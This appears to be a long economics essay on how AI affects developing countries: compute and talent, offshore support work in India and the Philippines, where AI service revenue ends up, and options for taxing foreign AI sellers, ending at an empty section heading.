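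A researcher choosing between two employers may prefer the one that can offer more computing time, wherever the machines are. In that case the attraction comes from the company's budget. The five American hyperscalers expected to spend more than $750 billion between them in 2026, more than Argentina's yearly output. Because the companies that can pay for the most chips can also pay the highest salaries, much of the attraction that seems to come from chips probably comes from capital.

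Separating capital from talent is harder because the Bay Area has both. China and the Emirates are partial tests. China has far less compute than the United States, but its large pool of engineers and domestic funding have helped it produce several strong developers. The Emirates have plenty of money and a fast-growing number of chips, but before 2025 they gained only about one top researcher a month. They have since done much better at attracting ordinary AI workers, for whom high pay and low taxes may be enough. Both cases suggest that money and chips attract people who use AI sooner than they create a research community, although Emirati spending is too recent for a firm judgement.

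India could provide a better test, because its new data centres are going to places such as Mumbai and Gujarat, while its software industry is centred in Bangalore. If chips attract specialists, AI firms should start to favour Mumbai and Gujarat over Bangalore once the sites open. Otherwise, specialists will probably stay in Bangalore, or keep leaving for California, and use the new chips remotely.

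## What AI does to service exports from developing countries

Cheap computers and submarine cables helped India and the Philippines export services because people at both ends still did the work, whereas an AI system can do part of the work itself. A contractor in Manila can use chips in Virginia to serve its clients better, but a client such as a bank in Sydney can rent the same chips and may need the contractor much less.

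### Four effects on offshore work

AI can replace offshore workers, as when the Sydney bank ends its Manila contract and uses software to answer its customers. It can also help the workers by drafting replies and finding the right page of the manual during a call. The contractor then needs fewer agents for the same number of calls, but each call costs less, so the bank may send Manila some work it used to do in Sydney.

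The other two effects come from the time a client spends explaining a job it sends abroad, checking the result and asking for changes, perhaps in a second language. AI can cut that time, so more tasks become worth sending abroad, but it can also let the client do the task alone.

Suppose a manager in Sydney, whose time costs $60 an hour, orders a brochure from a designer in Manila for $10 and spends half an hour on instructions and corrections. The brochure costs $40 in total. With AI software, the manager can make it alone in 25 minutes, for $25 of time and $1 of software. The designer would lose this job even if they worked for free, because the manager's half hour alone costs $30. But if AI translation and quick drafts cut that half hour to ten minutes, the designer's brochure costs $20 and the work stays in Manila. The figures are invented, and small changes in them reverse the result.

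### The cost of a support contact

A contact-centre worker in the Philippines brings in about $20,100 of revenue a year, according to *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026) by IBPAP, the trade association of the country's outsourcing firms. If that worker handles 12,000 calls and messages a year, or about 50 per working day, the client pays roughly $1.67 for each.

Suppose an AI system costs $0.30 per contact and passes the 20% of contacts it cannot finish to the same agent. All the numbers in this example except the revenue per worker are illustrative.

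cost per contact = AI price + (share passed on × agent's price) = $0.30 + (0.20 × $1.67) = about $0.63

The client saves more than 60%. For every 100 contacts, the agents' employer used to receive $167 and now receives $33. The table varies the AI price and the share of contacts passed on:

| AI price per contact | Share passed to an agent | Client pays per 100 contacts | Offshore contractor receives | Contacts needed to keep all agents busy |
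|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | All | $167 | $167 | 100 |
| $0.30 | 20% | $63 | $33 | 500 |
| $0.05 | 20% | $38 | $33 | 500 |
| $1.00 | 20% | $133 | $33 | 500 |
| $0.30 | 50% | $114 | $84 | 200 |
| $0.30 | 5% | $38 | $8 | 2,000 |

The price of AI mainly affects whether the client switches. With a 20% failure rate, switching saves money as long as AI costs less than about $1.34 per contact. After the switch, a lower price saves the client more money but doesn't reduce the agents' work any further, because that work depends on how often the AI fails. At $0.30 per contact, AI would be worth trying even if it failed four times out of five, though customers who had to explain everything twice might leave the bank.

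Human agents cannot easily win the work back by charging less. To undercut the AI, they would have to charge under $0.38 per contact, less than a quarter of the present price.

Demand could grow as support gets cheaper. If each 1% fall in price led to 1% more contacts, contacts would rise to about 2.6 times their original number, and the agents would keep a little over half of their work. For them to keep all of it, each 1% fall in price would have to lead to about 1.7% more contacts. That seems unlikely for a bank's help line, since cheaper support does not make people lose their cards more often. It is more plausible for software, because many companies want programs they cannot afford.

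The example probably overstates the loss in one respect, because the contacts that AI passes to agents are the difficult ones and may take longer. If they take twice as long, the contractor receives $67 per 100 contacts and keeps 40% of its agents.

Work could also move back to the client's country. If an agent in Sydney costs $6 per contact, using AI, with a Sydney agent for the difficult fifth of contacts, costs $1.50 per contact, less than the bank paid Manila before. A company that went offshore only to save money could therefore bring the work back and still pay less than it does now, although combining AI with agents in Manila would be far cheaper.

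Manila could also gain work under the same arithmetic. A company that has always answered its customers at home might adopt AI and send only the difficult contacts abroad, because that part of the work is small and easier to hand over. Manila would gain 20 contacts for every 100 the company receives. To replace the 80 it loses from every 100 of its existing contacts, it would need the difficult ones from another 400 that companies now handle at home.

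### Evidence on output and hiring

The best-known study of AI in customer support (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) measured how much a conversational AI assistant helped human agents, and the World Bank gives the gain in output as 15%. If the assistant cost nothing and the contractor passed on the whole gain, the $1.67 contact would cost $1.45, and the same number of contacts would need 13% fewer agents. Demand would have to grow by 15% to keep them all employed, compared with 400% in the example where AI handles four contacts in five. The study is good evidence about assistants but much weaker evidence about software that handles whole conversations.

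Research on hiring in South Asia comes closer to showing that AI replaces workers. The World Bank (2025) found that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, job listings fell by about 20% in the occupations most exposed to AI and most replaceable by it, relative to other occupations. Because the figure is relative, a 10% fall in listings for the exposed occupations and a 12.5% rise in other listings would also produce a 20% fall. Listings also count openings rather than workers, and a firm can stop advertising for a while without dismissing anyone.

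The *World Development Report 2026* finds that, across 196,202 firms, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to AI was associated with a 1.6% fall in job postings. The fall was larger among the local affiliates of multinationals and smaller among firms with no foreign customers. The World Bank thinks the difference arises because a multinational can easily move an automated task to another country, though local firms have also been slower to adopt AI.

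*Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge 2026), a presentation by the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, compares outsourcing occupations with others. Outsourcing firms adopted AI quickly. After ChatGPT's release, India's exports of outsourcing services surged even as these firms advertised fewer jobs. The losses fell mostly on younger workers with upper-middle skills.

One would expect this pattern if AI were helping experienced workers produce more. But firms may have been using staff they had hired in earlier years, and the large offices of their own that multinationals were opening in India could also explain it. The export figures also stop in mid-2025, before many companies had tried to automate whole conversations or software projects.

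AI seems to have affected jobs much less in poorer countries than in high-income ones. A study of job postings in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025 found a clear fall in postings for jobs that AI could replace in high-income countries, and a small, statistically insignificant fall elsewhere. The World Bank attributes the difference to slow adoption of AI in developing countries.

Slow adoption of AI at home may protect a developing country's domestic service jobs without protecting those that serve foreign clients. Whether a bank in Lagos automates its help desk depends on Nigerian firms, but whether a contractor in Manila keeps its contract may depend on a bank in Sydney. The larger fall in job postings at globally connected South Asian firms fits this pattern.

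### India

India's tech industry was still growing in the latest figures. Nasscom, the industry's main association, reports in *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) that revenue rose 6.1% to $315 billion in the financial year to March 2026, including $246 billion from exports. Outlook Business reports that employment rose 2.3% to 5.95 million, so revenue per worker grew by almost 4% before inflation.

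These totals cover far more than call centres. IT services brought in $149 billion, engineering and research $63 billion, and business process work, which includes call centres and back offices, $59 billion. Nasscom names global capability centres, the offices that multinationals run for their own use, as one of the main sources of growth. So India's exports can rise even while its outsourcing firms struggle, and foreign companies may own the profits from that growth.

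The large outsourcing firms are growing more slowly. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports that the top five added 16,055 people in total from April to September 2026. They added only 3,097 in the same period a year earlier, when Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest, was laying off nearly 20,000. Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight expects the five, which together employ more than a million people, to add fewer than 40,000 over the full year, which would be their smallest increase in a decade.

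Headcount at major Indian technology companies fell 3% in 2026, according to the staffing firm Xpheno, cited in the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). The companies' own figures are better evidence for the largest firms. Infosys, for example, had 332,542 employees at the end of September, 551 more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). The figures may differ because Xpheno covered a different group of firms or a different period.

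AI is one of several reasons for the slow growth. *IT Services* (2026), by the Indian credit rating agency ICRA, describes a slowdown in demand that had lasted several quarters before AI became a new disruption. ICRA's sample of companies grew by 3.6% in the year to March 2025, and ICRA expected growth of 2–3% the next year and 3–4% the year after. Clients in America and Europe have been cautious because of the economy. Business Standard also reports that stricter American visa rules have pushed Indian firms to hire more local workers in the United States.

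The effect of AI shows more clearly in prices and in the kinds of people firms hire. A general slump would reduce most kinds of hiring, but Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that overall IT hiring was down 3% while hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing by about 16%. People with five to twelve years of experience were losing jobs in software maintenance, manual testing and basic technical support. Staffing companies have an interest in saying that the skills firms need are changing, but the jobs being lost also involve routine tasks that AI does well.

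The mid-career losses seem to conflict with Ohnsorge's finding that entry-level workers suffer most, as does the fact that new graduates made up 60–65% of the large firms' net hiring. The data may explain part of the conflict, because Indian firms recruit thousands of graduates directly from engineering colleges and a database of online listings could miss many of them. Graduates are also cheap, which matters to a firm whose clients are demanding lower prices.

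In Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026), Vasu says AI has reduced prices and revenue for traditional work but has also helped firms protect their profit margins. The head of the outsourcing firm LTM said rivals were competing for large traditional contracts at prices that were becoming "a bit unmanageable".

Indian firms are also selling services built on AI. TCS reported annualized AI revenue of $3.1 billion, more than a tenth of its sales, and Nasscom estimates $10–12 billion for the whole industry, or 3–4% of revenue. Companies define AI revenue differently (EconoTimes, *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth*, 2026), and some of it may be work that the same clients would have bought anyway under another name.

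### The Philippines

The Philippines depends more heavily on the kind of work in the support example. Inquirer's *IT-business process management revenues top $40B in 2025* puts outsourcing at about 8% of the country's GDP. In 2025, the industry had revenue of $40.3 billion and 1.89 million workers, of whom nearly nine in ten worked in contact centres and related business services. IBPAP's yearly figures since 2016 give these growth rates:

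| Period | Revenue growth per year | Employment growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2020–2024 | 9.4% | 8.4% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 5.0% | 2.6% |

Employment growth has more than halved since the boom of the early 2020s. AI could explain the slowdown, but so could a return to normal after companies rushed to move work online, since employment grew at a similar rate before the pandemic. Revenue per worker rose by only about 2% in 2025, which ordinary inflation could explain. If AI made agents much more productive, either the gain was still small across the industry or it went to clients as lower prices.

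AMRO (2026), an organisation that monitors Asian economies, reported that Philippine exports of information technology and other business services grew by 4.4%, the slowest rate in five years. It attributes the slowdown to the industry's concentration in routine tasks that AI can automate. However, Jack Madrid, president of the industry association IBPAP, said in July 2026 that AI was not yet used on a large scale in Philippine outsourcing, and that companies had found other work for the entry-level staff it had affected.

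IBPAP nevertheless cut its targets at the same briefing, as described in BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026):

| Forecast for 2028 | Revenue | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Original target, set in 2022 | $59 billion | 2.5 million |
| New best case | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million |
| New downside case | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million |

In the downside case, revenue is 7% higher than in 2025 and employment is about 2% lower, which would leave the country with 650,000 fewer jobs than it had planned for. Even in the best case, it would have 360,000 fewer jobs than planned.

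AI is only part of the reason for the cut. Madrid also mentioned slower decisions by buyers and competition from South Africa, Egypt, Poland, Vietnam, Colombia and Costa Rica. The downside case allows for poor infrastructure, skill shortages and government policies that discourage investors. IBPAP says foreign companies complain particularly about local officials.

AI could also increase competition between exporting countries. IBPAP advertises the Philippines' neutral accent and cultural closeness to the United States, and North American clients buy 65–70% of its services. If software can translate speech or soften an accent, Vietnam and Egypt can compete for more of this work, while Philippine firms can compete for Japanese or German clients. The country with the best English probably has the most to lose, since it already has the clients.

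IBPAP estimates that the Philippines had 17% of the world's workers in outsourced IT and business services in 2025, up from 15% in 2022. Philippine exporters were therefore winning work from other places while AI spread, and a collapse like the one in the support example had not begun.

### Could new trade make up for the lost work?

Optimists point to the World Bank's estimate that generative AI could automate only 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, which implies that most workers there will not lose their jobs to it. They also argue that AI will make many more services tradable, as happened with the Manila designer's brochure when the manager's half hour fell to ten minutes.

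The best evidence that AI increases trade in services comes from mobile phone apps. When someone in Lagos uses a foreign app, Nigeria imports a service from the developer's country. *AI, Trade and Creative Destruction* (Trefler and Sun, 2022) combined download data for 2014–2020 with the AI patents held by each app's parent company. It found that AI multiplied an app's foreign downloads by about six and doubled the number of apps that companies exported.

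*The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade* matched individual patents to 35,575 popular apps and measured the apps' foreign users. AI raised the number of foreign users by 2.67 on a logarithmic scale, or about fourteenfold. The effect was half as large where the users' government strongly restricted sending data abroad. If the halving applies to the logarithm, the increase there would be about fourfold.

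Successful apps earn money that their owners can spend on AI, so a simple comparison could confuse cause and effect. To avoid this, the researchers relied on the fact that countries with many AI experts can build AI-heavy apps more cheaply. The method is sensible, but such countries tend to have more investors and larger technology firms, which could also help their apps abroad. The difference between six and fourteen suggests the size of the effect is uncertain, although the two studies did not measure quite the same thing.

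The bigger problem for the Manila contractor is that the advantage went to countries rich in AI expertise. The apps in the study used AI that their own companies had patented, mostly before generative AI. A contractor that rents a model from an American company has the same tool as its rivals. AI may help it reach new clients, but it will not have the lead over competitors that those app companies had.

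The largest projection comes from the WTO's *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth* (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, 2025), which reports that AI could make world trade 34–37% larger in 2040 than it would otherwise be, or about two extra percentage points of growth a year over fifteen years. In the WTO's simulations, trade increases because AI lowers the cost of trading, AI services themselves become a large traded product, and productivity rises most in industries that already trade a lot. WITA, an American trade association that republished the WTO's account, says the largest growth is in digitally deliverable services.

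*Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025) explains the model behind the projection. In the model, companies move tasks from workers to AI services, which raises productivity. The four scenarios differ in how far less-prepared economies catch up. In the best one, world GDP is 13.2% higher after fifteen years. Workers and owners of capital all gain in real terms, but capital takes a larger share.

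World trade can grow without India or the Philippines exporting more. When the Sydney bank replaces a Philippine contractor with an AI service from the United States, Philippine exports fall, but the new purchase counts as trade in AI services, one of the three sources of the projected increase. Trade is projected to grow by about a third whether or not poor countries catch up, so catching up mainly affects who gets the gains. Nova News quotes the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, as saying that if the digital divide persists, incomes could rise by about 14% by 2040 in richer economies but by only 8% in poorer ones.

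The simulations also assume that trading costs fall, so they are not evidence that AI will make more tasks worth sending abroad. If clients mostly use AI to do the work themselves, one of the main reasons for the simulated increase becomes much weaker.

Pessimists can accept that few jobs in developing countries are exposed to AI and still expect serious harm, because the exposed jobs are among the best and can include most of those that graduates hope for. The World Bank notes that in Kenya, information technology, professional services and finance accounted for only 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have set themselves up as regional centres for service exports, in a region where youth unemployment exceeds 25–30% in some countries and educated people have the most trouble finding work.

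For established exporters, the evidence up to late 2026 supports a position between the optimistic and pessimistic views. Exports were still growing, but employment was growing more slowly than revenue, and hiring for routine work had weakened. The past few years give more support to the optimistic view. The pessimistic view rests on how quickly AI is getting better at finishing tasks without help. In the support example, the outcome for agents depended almost entirely on how often AI failed to do that.

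### Who uses AI

The benefits to an exporter depend on its own use of AI, and its losses depend partly on its clients' use. Both vary enormously between countries. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, analysed a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They divided each country's share of the conversations by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use:

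| Country | Use relative to working-age population |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7 |
| Singapore | 4.6 |
| Australia | 4.1 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

By this measure, a working-age Australian uses Claude about fifteen times as much as a working-age Indian. Because India is so large, it still had 7.2% of all conversations, second only to the United States with 21.6%. More than half of Indian use was for programming, compared with about a third worldwide, which suggests that the software industry accounts for much of the country's use.

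The scores date from August 2025 and cover a single company's chat product. They leave out companies that connect Claude to their own software, which is how a contractor would normally automate its calls, so they may understate AI use among exporters. Other measures also show a gap, though a smaller one. Demombynes, Langbein and Weber find in *From predictions to practice* that the rate of AI adoption in middle-income countries is a quarter of the rate in high-income ones, and that adoption has barely started in the poorest. The World Bank reports that employers in rich countries asked for AI skills in a much larger share of their job postings in the first half of 2025, over five times the share in middle-income countries.

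People in low-use countries were also more likely than those in high-use countries to hand Claude a complete task instead of working on it with the model. Appel and colleagues found this even after allowing for differences in the kinds of task, and they do not know why. People may learn to work with AI as they use it more. If so, workers in India and Nigeria are getting less of the help that raised the output of the support agents.

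If clients in Australia adopt AI faster than contractors in the Philippines do, the contractors will lose work before they become more productive. The International Labour Organization (ILO), summarising a joint study with the World Bank, warns that disruption in developing economies may come faster than productivity gains. The Manila contractor is better placed than most firms in its country because it has good connections, English-speaking staff and foreign clients who will show it what they want.

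Access to AI alone does not ensure that a business benefits. The World Bank describes a trial in Kenya that gave small businesses an AI chatbot as a mentor. Businesses that were already doing well improved because their owners asked for advice that suited them. Weaker businesses did worse than before because their owners were more likely to follow generic advice that did not fit.

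## Where the income from AI services ends up

Suppose a hotel group in Accra pays $100 for an AI service that answers its guests' messages. The seller builds the service on a model from a developer such as Anthropic. The developer rents chips from a cloud operator, which buys servers and electricity. Each company keeps part of the $100 and passes on the rest. How much stays in Ghana depends mostly on which of these companies are Ghanaian, and much less on where the chips are.

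### Following the $100

Few companies publish enough to show where their income goes. Epoch AI could break down the spending of only three AI developers, Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, which means it spent about 58 cents on them for every dollar of revenue. That spending includes more than the cost of serving customers, so the ratio understates what Anthropic earns on each sale.

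In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs $4.5 million to install, including $3 million for the server. Running it costs $190,000 a year, including $105,000 for electricity. In October 2025, cloud companies quoted rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack.

Large customers on long contracts pay less, so the example below assumes a rent of $2.2 million. As in the earlier chip-hour example, the server lasts four years and everything else fifteen. The application seller's share is invented because no good published figure exists.

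| Who receives the money | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Application seller | $40 | Invented |
| Model developer | $25 | Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute spending |
| Cloud operator, for overheads, interest, tax and profit | $18 | What is left of the assumed rent |
| Makers of chips and servers | $12 | Estimated cost, assumed rent |
| Suppliers of land, buildings, cooling and electrical plant | $2 | Estimated cost, assumed rent |
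| Electricity supplier | $2 | Estimated cost, assumed rent |
| Maintenance, network and other running costs | $1 | Estimated cost, assumed rent |

If the seller is American and the chips are in Virginia, none of the $100 stays in Ghana. If the seller is Ghanaian, $40 stays, even though the model and the chips are foreign. If the chips are in Ghana but all the companies in the chain are foreign, at most $5 stays, and less if the cooling equipment and the fuel for the power station are imports.

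This comparison depends little on the invented $40. The inputs that a host country could supply cost about 13% of what the cloud operator receives. Even if the hotel group rented chips directly and the whole $100 went to the operator, hosting would bring in only about $13 before tax, or less than $5 at the rents that companies quoted in 2025.

The $12 for servers goes mostly to a few companies in the United States and Asia. Memory makers receive much of this money, because memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

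In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts, which the Financial Times verified, showing that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which were payments to Microsoft. Investors covered the gap between revenue and costs, so some users of AI, in Accra as elsewhere, were paying less than it cost to serve them.

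### Output and national income

A foreign-owned data centre can raise a country's GDP far more than it raises gross national income, which counts what residents earn and so leaves out the foreign owners' profits.

Suppose a foreign company installs 1,000 of these racks in a developing country and rents them to customers abroad. All the running costs go to local workers and suppliers who import nothing, and the government taxes profits at 20%.

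| Item | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Rent from foreign customers | 2,200 |
| Local workers and suppliers | −190 |
| Wear on servers and buildings | −850 |
| Profit before tax | 1,160 |
| Tax paid to the host country | −232 |
| Profit of the foreign owners | 928 |

GDP rises by the full $2.2 billion. Gross national income rises by $1.27 billion, because $928 million belongs to the foreign owners. The $1.27 billion overstates what residents receive, because it includes the $850 million that the owners need to replace equipment, most of which they will import. Residents receive $422 million, about a fifth of the rise in GDP, made up of $190 million in local costs and $232 million in tax.

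The company can also reduce the tax. Suppose its foreign headquarters signs the contracts with customers and pays the local subsidiary its costs plus 15%. The subsidiary then has revenue of $1,196 million and a profit of $156 million, on which it owes $31 million in tax. Residents receive $221 million, about half as much as before, although the same machines do the same work.

Building data centers also adds less to the host economy than the amount invested would suggest. Carpinelli and colleagues found that investment in technology added more than one percentage point to American growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting imported equipment. Most other countries would have to import even more, since the United States designs the chips. The server accounts for two-thirds of the cost of an installed rack, while land and the building account for only about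 8%.

### When AI makes exports cheaper

A country that neither hosts data centres nor buys AI can still lose income if AI lowers the price of its exports relative to its imports, a ratio economists call the terms of trade. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that labour-saving technology can worsen the terms of trade of labour-rich countries enough to make them poorer as a whole.

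In their model, a developing country exports the products of its labour, and rich countries combine these with capital to make consumer goods. Capital here includes the skills of trained people as well as machines. World output is

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is the world's capital, L is its labour, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. A labour-saving invention raises α. The developing country's export price equals labour's share of output per worker, or (1 − α) × Y/L.

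Suppose the new technology raises capital's share of income, α, from 0.4 to 0.5. Capital is measured so that the technology becomes profitable at 1 unit per unit of labour. If the world has 2 units of capital per unit of labour, world output grows by 7%, but the price of the developing country's exports falls by 11%. With 10 units, output grows by 26% and the export price rises by 5%.

The result changes because the technology has two opposing effects. It takes over some of the work, which lowers demand for labour, but it also makes the world richer, which raises demand for the labour that remains. The second effect is larger only if there is enough capital. For a small rise in α from 0.4, the two effects balance at about 5.3 units of capital per unit of labour.

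A country that owns capital gets some of the gains. With 2 units of capital per unit of labour, a small rise in capital's share of income (α) hurts only countries that own less than about 46% of the world's average capital per worker. Korinek and Stiglitz think China may be among the winners because its economy has already moved away from relying on cheap labour.

These losses are also short-run, since the model holds the amount of capital fixed. Over time, higher returns lead people to invest more, and the extra capital raises wages. If capital and labour are the only inputs and the long-run return on capital stays the same, workers end up better off. Korinek and Stiglitz show that workers can still lose in the long run if production also needs an input in fixed supply, such as land or natural resources, because its owners may then take the gains.

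The argument fits the Philippines better than Ghana, because the Philippines sells customer support and loses when its price falls, while the hotel group in Accra buys support and gains. Even for exporters, the evidence so far is partial, since India's outsourcing firms have had to cut prices while the country's service exports have kept growing.

Losses are also harder to compensate between countries than within one. A government can tax the people who gain from a new technology and help those who lose. No government can do this across borders, so a country that loses may go uncompensated even if the world as a whole gains.

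### Do suppliers keep the gains?

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that AI costs a lot to develop and very little to copy, so a few firms can serve the whole world. They warn that the countries where these firms are based could collect most of the profits and become "superstar countries".

There is some evidence that income from AI services goes mainly to American companies. A few of them own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts revenue growth at the leading developers at three- to fourfold a year in 2026. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Switching providers can also be expensive, because big customers often sign contracts that commit them to a minimum yearly spend and include dedicated capacity and special security features. A customer such as a hotel group would also have to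 connect any new service to its booking system.

But AI is getting cheaper quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

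In the hotel example, the seller pays $60 for the model. After a year, the same work would cost about $5 at Roodman's rate, or $6 to $12 at the slower one. To save that much, the seller has to keep switching to the cheapest suitable model, and answering guests may not get cheaper as fast as answering test questions. But prices fall so much that even a careless seller should save a lot, and competition should make sellers pass much of the saving on to the hotel group.

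Company accounts are better evidence of what suppliers earn than lower prices are, because suppliers' costs are falling too. OpenAI made an operating loss of almost $21 billion in 2025. Anthropic's operating loss was $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Neither developer had yet turned its lead into profit, though their spending on research could pay off later.

Chip owners seem to be in a stronger position. Anthropic's revenue fell from 2.08 times its compute and infrastructure spending in the second quarter to 1.72 times in the third, mainly because it bought $5 billion of compute at higher, short-term prices. When chips are scarce, some of a developer's income goes to the chips' owners. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a data centre could pay for itself in about a year at the rents quoted in 2025, although discounts and idle time would make it take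 longer.

Epoch AI found that the capital spending of the five American hyperscalers was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If demand falls short of their expectations, they will keep much less of the gain than their rents suggest.

Cheap rivals limit what developers can charge but may not take the market. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open-weight models that run on an ordinary graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, replies that the leading companies' prices are also falling at every level of performance. OpenAI itself made the small model that matched the score in the science example. On this view, buyers pay less, but often to the same few companies.

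Total spending on AI keeps rising because customers use much more of it. If revenue triples or quadruples while prices fall 13-fold, customers must be buying 40 to 50 times as much work a year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern for compute. A developing country could therefore get much more for its money and still send more abroad every year.

Buyers will probably get most of the gains from routine jobs, such as answering hotel guests, because many models can do them. Suppliers can keep more when a buyer needs the newest model, because it has few substitutes until rivals catch up.

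### Taxing a seller with no office in the country

Most countries tax a foreign company's profits only if it has a fixed place of business there, such as an office or a factory. A company can sell AI services to hotels in Accra from Virginia without having either in Ghana. If its software replaces hotel staff, Ghana loses the tax on their wages and may collect none on the company's profits. Many countries also withhold some tax from payments for foreign services, but tax treaties often limit this.

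Hosting the chips doesn't guarantee a country the profit, because a company can arrange for it to appear elsewhere, as the subsidiary paid at cost plus 15% shows. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that companies can easily manipulate the prices they charge their own subsidiaries, and suggest dividing each company's worldwide profit between countries by a formula. A formula based only on sales would be harder to manipulate, though they warn that it might disadvantage developing countries.

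Several European governments have instead introduced digital services taxes, which apply to a company's revenue from local users whether or not it has an office in the country. A 3% tax on the hotel group's $100 would raise $3, about as much as Ghana would get from supplying the data centre's electricity and maintenance. A formula that allocated profits by sales would raise a similar amount if the seller's profit were 10% of sales and Ghana taxed it at 30%. But a profit tax would have raised nothing from OpenAI in 2025, because OpenAI made no profit. A tax on revenue raises money even when the seller makes a loss, although the seller may pass the cost on to its customers.

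Existing digital services taxes mostly target online advertising, marketplaces and social media, so governments might have to rewrite them to cover AI. They would also risk retaliation, since the United States threatened tariffs on countries that kept their digital services taxes, which mostly targeted American companies. A small country that exports clothing or farm goods to the United States could easily lose more from a tariff than it would collect from AI companies.

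### The end of the customs moratorium

Governments could also charge customs duties on AI services from abroad, though a WTO moratorium was an obstacle until 2026. WTO members agreed in 1998 not to charge duties on electronic transmissions and regularly renewed this commitment (IISD, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, 2026). PwC's *WTO electronic transmissions moratorium expires* lists software downloads, cloud services, video games and music among the things it covered. Its exact scope was never clear, and according to the World Trade Institute (2026), some interpretations include the content itself as well as its transmission.

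Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 but could not agree on how long to extend the WTO's moratorium on e-commerce tariffs, according to Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). The moratorium lapsed at the end of the month. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a later meeting of the WTO's General Council did not restore it.

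The lapse of the WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions has had little immediate effect on most trade. PwC (2026) reports that 66 members with about 70% of world trade decided to go ahead with a separate agreement on electronic commerce, which bans these duties among them. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that many other trade agreements also ban them, and that the moratorium had lapsed once before, from 1999 to 2001. By July, the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan had all questioned the separate agreement's status within the WTO, while Singapore and China defended the interim arrangements, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

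Countries outside these agreements are now freer to charge duties. A 10% duty would cost a foreign seller $10 on the hotel group's $100, while a Ghanaian seller that imported the model for $60 would pay $6. The duty would raise money and favour the local seller, but both sellers would probably raise their prices. It would also be hard to collect, because replies to hotel guests don't pass through customs and the government would have to rely on what buyers and sellers declared.

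### Taxing tokens where people use them

AI companies already bill many customers by the token, so a government could add a tax to the bill. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage charge that goes to the country where the user is. If a customer in Ghana bought $1 of tokens and the rate was 10%, Ghana would receive 10 cents, even if the chips were in Virginia. This would give countries without data centres a share of the revenue.

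Ghana would receive nothing from the hotel group under this proposal, however, because the tax applies only to final consumers. Irwin and colleagues exempt purchases by businesses to avoid discouraging investment in AI. Small AI companies would be exempt too. The tax would therefore resemble a value-added tax, which many countries already charge on digital services from abroad.

The tax would be difficult to enforce. Irwin and colleagues want cloud operators to check how many tokens a developer has sold. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's workings. They acknowledge that reliable methods for the first two steps don't exist yet, and that a company running an open-weight model on its own machines could escape the tax. Ghana would also need an American cloud operator to report to its tax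 office, and the US government could object.

A percentage tax would also raise less as AI gets cheaper, unless people use much more of it. If the cost of a task falls 13-fold in a year, so does the tax on it. A fixed charge per token would avoid some of this problem but would be unfair to speakers of some languages, since the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. Irwin and colleagues propose different rates by language and type of model, which would make the tax more complicated. To reduce the risk of American retaliation, they suggest that groups of countries introduce the tax together.

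### Bidding for data centres

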